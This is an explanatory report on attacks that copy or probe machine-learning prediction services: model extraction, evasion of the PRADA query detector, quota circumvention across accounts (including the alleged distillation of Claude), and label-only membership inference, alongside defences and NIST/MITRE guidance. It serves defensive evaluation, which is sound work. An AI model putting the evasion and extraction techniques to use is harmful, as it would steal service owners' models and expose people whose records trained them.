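For a customer who wants to avoid fees on $N$ future predictions, $V$ is $Np$, so the attack saves money when $N > q + F/p$. Suppose the attack takes one day of an engineer's work, which costs \$500. At Amazon's 2016 price, \$500 buys five million predictions. Copying the softmax model then saves money for a customer who needs more than 5,000,260 predictions if the API returns confidence values, or more than 5,026,000 if it returns only labels. The hundredfold increase in queries hardly changes the decision, because labour makes up nearly all the cost.

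At a dollar per prediction, the same increase matters a great deal. The attack saves money only for a customer who needs more than 760 predictions if the API returns confidence values, or more than 26,500 if it doesn't, so hiding the values removes the incentive for most small customers. Hiding them can also deter an attacker when a quota slows the extra queries. An attack that takes 108 days is of little use against a model that the owner retrains every month, unless the model changes very little each time.

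This calculation assumes that the attacker buys queries only for the attack. A customer who already sends 30,000 real records a month can train a surrogate on the answers without paying for extra predictions. Those records aren't ideal for finding the model's boundaries, but they are the kind of input where the customer wants the copy to match the model.

Someone trying to get past a detector may gain much more than they spend on queries. MITRE lists a 2019 case in which researchers at Silent Break Security built a copy of Proofpoint's email filter and used what they learned from it to get past the live system. An owner of a fraud or spam filter should compare the cost of an attack with what a criminal could earn from one successful evasion. RAND's guide *Model Extraction* rates the difficulty of copying a model's behaviour as low to moderate.

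### Results that look safer than they are

Testing with a weak attack can make a service look safer than it is. Juuti and colleagues compared their own attacks with an older one that used a fixed learning rate and trained the copy only briefly in each round. With about 102,400 queries to the digit classifier, the older attack reached 95.1% agreement and the newer one 97.9%. On traffic signs, the newer methods raised agreement by up to 46 percentage points, so an owner who tested only the older attack would have badly underestimated that model's exposure.

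Agreement can also be the wrong measure. On the digits, the newer attack raised agreement by less than three points, but the share of altered images that fooled the original model rose from 56.2% to 87.7%. For images altered to produce one particular wrong label, the share rose from 10.6% to 39.9%.

The same problem arises when an owner compares interfaces with and without probabilities. Juuti and colleagues found that probabilities had almost no effect on agreement in their experiments but always made altered images more likely to fool the original. An owner who measured only agreement would have concluded that hiding the probabilities achieved almost nothing. Other researchers have found larger effects on agreement, so an owner can't assume that either result will carry over to a different model.

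The test result also depends on the copy's architecture. Juuti and colleagues built five digit classifiers of increasing complexity and tried to copy each one using all five designs. Copies simpler than the original agreed with it much less, and some attacks failed completely. More complex copies usually agreed with it at least as well as copies with the same design. However, in 19 of 20 combinations, copies with a different design were less successful at fooling the original than copies with the same design. A tester who is worried about evasion should therefore include a copy with the same architecture as the original.

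Easy test data can make a copy look more accurate than it is. If a fraud detector flags 1% of transactions, a copy that calls every transaction legitimate agrees with it 99% of the time. The owner should report agreement separately for each class and for cases near the decision boundary, where a customer or criminal is most likely to care about the answer.

Parameter counts can also mislead. The 2,225-parameter census network from 2016 had only 20 hidden units, because most of its parameters were connections from its 105 inputs. A network of about the same size with ten inputs and five classes would have 139 hidden units and could have a much more complicated decision boundary. An owner can infer little about such a network from the 2016 result of roughly 100 label-only queries per parameter. More layers don't necessarily mean more parameters. The three-layer digit classifier in *PRADA* had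 1,090,171 parameters, while the five-layer one had 488,571.

A single training run is also weak evidence. *ES Attack* (2020) describes a method that trains copies on artificial images. In one test, the copy of a digit classifier was 92.03% accurate when the service returned full probabilities and 96.69% accurate when it rounded them. Rounding can't give the attacker more information, so the improvement presumably came from chance differences in training. An owner should repeat each attack several times before deciding that a restriction has helped.

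### Input checks and query quotas

Refusing blank fields causes little trouble if customers don't need them, but the tree and Amazon attacks can continue with complete inputs. The service can also reject impossible inputs, such as a negative age or a photograph made of random pixels. This stops some attacks that rely on uniformly random inputs, but an attacker with real records can still train a surrogate. For image models, Juuti and colleagues found that attackers needed some real images anyway to reach high agreement on real test data. The owner should repeat the attacks using only inputs that pass the checks, and count how many honest requests the checks reject.

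Quotas help most when an attack needs many queries. A limit of 1,000 a day does not protect a logistic regression whose parameters can be computed from 41 answers. The same limit delays the label-only attack on the 20-unit network by months for an attacker with one account, but by only 11 days for an attacker with ten. MITRE recommends combining short-term limits on rate and simultaneous requests with longer-term quotas, and applying them by user, key, organisation or device. It also recommends watching for attackers who spread requests across accounts or use stolen credentials.

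The alleged distillation of Claude shows why per-account limits may not be enough. By Anthropic's count, the accounts involved averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each. A quota low enough to stop the average account might also have stopped many ordinary customers.

### Detecting unusual patterns

A service can look for extraction in the pattern of a client's queries as well as their number. The detector in *PRADA* measures how far each new query is from the nearest earlier query that received the same label from the model. To save memory, it compares the new query with only a selection of earlier ones. The distances between ordinary queries should roughly follow a bell curve. Many attacks create new inputs by changing earlier ones by a fixed amount, so the distances between their queries cluster around a few values.

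Once it has more than 100 distances, the detector removes the extreme ones, sorts the remaining $n$ from smallest to largest as $x_{(1)}, \dots, x_{(n)}$, and calculates the Shapiro–Wilk statistic,

$$W = \frac{\left(\sum_i a_i x_{(i)}\right)^2}{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^2}.$$

The constants $a_i$ come from the expected values of a sorted sample from a bell curve, and $\bar{x}$ is the average distance. $W$ is close to 1 when the distances fit the curve. The detector raises an alarm when $W$ falls below a threshold the owner sets.

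In the main test on the digit classifier, the detector raised no false alarms and caught two attacks only 20 to 40 queries after they switched from real images to synthetic ones. It caught a line-search attack after 5,560 queries, once the attacker had finished sending about 5,000 random images.

The traffic-sign model was harder to protect. At the threshold that gave no false alarms, the detector never detected one of the four attacks. A stricter threshold caught it after 440 queries, with false alarms in 0.1% of blocks of 50 honest queries. But that false-alarm rate leaves out a realistic case in which a car sends a series of photographs of the same sign as it approaches. These photographs are very similar, so the stricter threshold produced many false alarms. Juuti and colleagues conclude that their detector may not be reliable enough for every service.

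Small false-alarm rates also add up. At an intermediate threshold, the false-alarm rate on the traffic-sign model was 0.6% of blocks. A client who sends 6,000 queries sends 120 blocks, so the owner can expect about 0.7 false alarms per client. That may be acceptable if an alarm leads to a manual check, but not if it closes the account.

The detector is poorly suited to the simplest attacks. Juuti and colleagues counted clients who sent random images as honest users, and the detector classified them as normal. Equation-solving on a logistic regression also uses random inputs, and it can finish before the detector has enough distances to start testing.

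Later evaluations found larger gaps. *ES Attack* reports that the detector flagged none of 300,000 synthetic images sent to a digit classifier, probably because the distances between them were so small. It also describes the detector as too slow for a commercial service. *D-ADD* (2025) tested the detector against Knockoff Nets, which queries a model with photographs from another source, and found the detector insensitive to that attack. Neither attack sends the mixture of real images and slightly altered versions that the detector was built to find.

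Juuti and colleagues had already found that an attacker could avoid detection by making extra queries, which raised the total to between four and eleven times the original, depending on the attack. The evasion that needed the most queries in their tests took about 110,000, which would cost \$11 at Amazon's 2016 price. Detection is therefore more useful as one source of evidence for a human investigator than as proof that nobody is copying the model.

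### What customers lose without confidence values

Confidence values let customers decide for themselves when to act on a prediction. Suppose it costs a shop \$5 to review an order and \$1,000 to accept a fraudulent one. Reviewing an order is then worthwhile if the probability of fraud is above 0.5%. If the service returns "fraud" only when the probability exceeds 50%, the shop would miss nearly all the orders it should review.

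Customers also use confidence values to rank cases. If a shop can review 100 orders a day and the service labels 300 as fraud, the labels don't show which 100 to choose. A hospital might want to send uncertain cases to a doctor, and an insurer might need the probability itself to set a price. Tramèr and colleagues acknowledge that some applications need confidence values, though perhaps at lower precision.

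An owner can sometimes make the customer's decision inside the service by agreeing on a threshold and returning only "review" or "accept". The threshold must stay fixed, because a client who can change it with each query can halve the range each time and locate the confidence value to within about 0.001 in ten queries. Returning a few broad bands, such as low, medium and high risk, can also leak information. An attacker who knows where the bands begin can search for inputs at their edges and recover the scale of a linear model.

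An owner could return only labels by default and give confidence values to customers who need them, after checking their identity. The audit should then cover attacks that those customers could make using the confidence values.

### Testing the privacy of training records

A service can protect its parameters well and still reveal whether someone's record was in the training data. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, gives the example of a medical study of patients with a rare disease, where learning that a person took part reveals their diagnosis. This kind of attack is called membership inference, and an owner needs to test for it separately.

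The simplest one uses only a label. The attacker guesses that a record was in the training set if the model classifies it correctly. When half the tested records are members, the share of correct guesses is

$$\frac{a_{\text{train}} + 1 - a_{\text{test}}}{2},$$

where $a_{\text{train}}$ and $a_{\text{test}}$ are the model's accuracy on training records and new records. A model with 100% training accuracy and 80% test accuracy gives the attacker 60% correct guesses, compared with 50% from chance. An owner can calculate this without running an attack.

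Choquette-Choo and colleagues showed in *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (2020) that stronger attacks can do about as well with labels alone as with confidence values. Models tend to be more confident about records they trained on, and these records tend to lie further from the decision boundary. The attacker can therefore measure how much a record must change before its label flips, and use that distance in place of the confidence value. A version that needs fewer queries shifts or rotates an image and checks how often the label stays the same. This version beat the simple guess but did less well than attacks using confidence values.

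The method also works on other kinds of data. The attacker adds random noise to numeric features or flips yes-or-no features, then measures how often the predicted label stays the same. With 10,000 queries, the method came within four percentage points of attacks that used confidence values. Those queries would have cost \$1 at Amazon's 2016 price. All the attacks became weaker as the training set grew, because the gap between training and test accuracy narrowed.

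An average success rate can give a poor picture of the risk to individuals. *OSLO* (2024) points out that earlier label-only attacks usually need many queries and find few members when false positives must be kept low. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 people were in a training set. An attack that identifies 60% of members but also flags 10% of non-members produces 600 correct flags and 9,900 wrong ones. Another that finds only 1% of members, with a false-positive rate of 0.01%, produces about ten of each, so each flag is much more likely to be right. *OSLO* proposes an attack that queries the target only once per record, so a strict quota may not help either.

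Differential privacy addresses this threat by limiting how much one record can affect the trained model. NIST recommends combining the mathematical guarantee of differential privacy with practical tests, because owners often choose weak settings to keep the model accurate. The 2020 US Census used $\epsilon = 19.61$, for which the factor $e^\epsilon$ in the definition is about 330 million. A bound that loose guarantees very little privacy, although the actual leakage may be much smaller than the bound allows.

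One practical test is to add artificial records, called canaries, to the training data and measure how easily an attacker can detect them. NIST names two public tools for running membership attacks, TensorFlow Privacy and ML Privacy Meter. It also describes attacks that estimate a property of the whole training set, such as the share of records with a sensitive characteristic. Some of these attacks need only predicted labels, and several studies found that differential privacy did not prevent them.

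### What NIST and MITRE advise

MITRE recommends returning only the outputs an application needs, and suggests withholding confidence scores or reducing their precision. It presents this as a way to make extraction harder, which fits the evidence better than claiming to prevent it. NIST's examples of defences against extraction are query limits, detection of suspicious queries, and designs that resist side-channel attacks, which use physical signals such as a chip's electromagnetic emissions. They don't include withholding confidence values.

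NIST warns that motivated attackers with enough resources can get around its suggested defences, including query limits. MITRE warns that query limits may not stop attacks that need few requests. For a two-class logistic regression that returns confidence values, MITRE's warning matters more.

NIST's claim that extracting even a functionally equivalent model is computationally prohibitive rests on a proof that the problem is NP-hard. The proof concerns the hardest cases and doesn't protect a logistic regression or a small tree. MITRE suggests computing features on the server so that attackers don't know how the service processes inputs. When Amazon's service did this in 2016, attackers needed more queries but could still extract the model.

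The definition in MITRE's *Extract AI Model* covers an attacker who trains a separate model to imitate the original's answers. An owner who tests only for that would miss an attacker who solves for the parameters directly or one who wants to learn about the training records. For all three threats, an owner can follow MITRE's advice to turn successful attacks into regression tests, which developers rerun automatically after each change, and to test again whenever the model, its interface or its intended use changes. For a prediction service, such changes include adding an explanation feature or restoring a confidence value at a customer's request.
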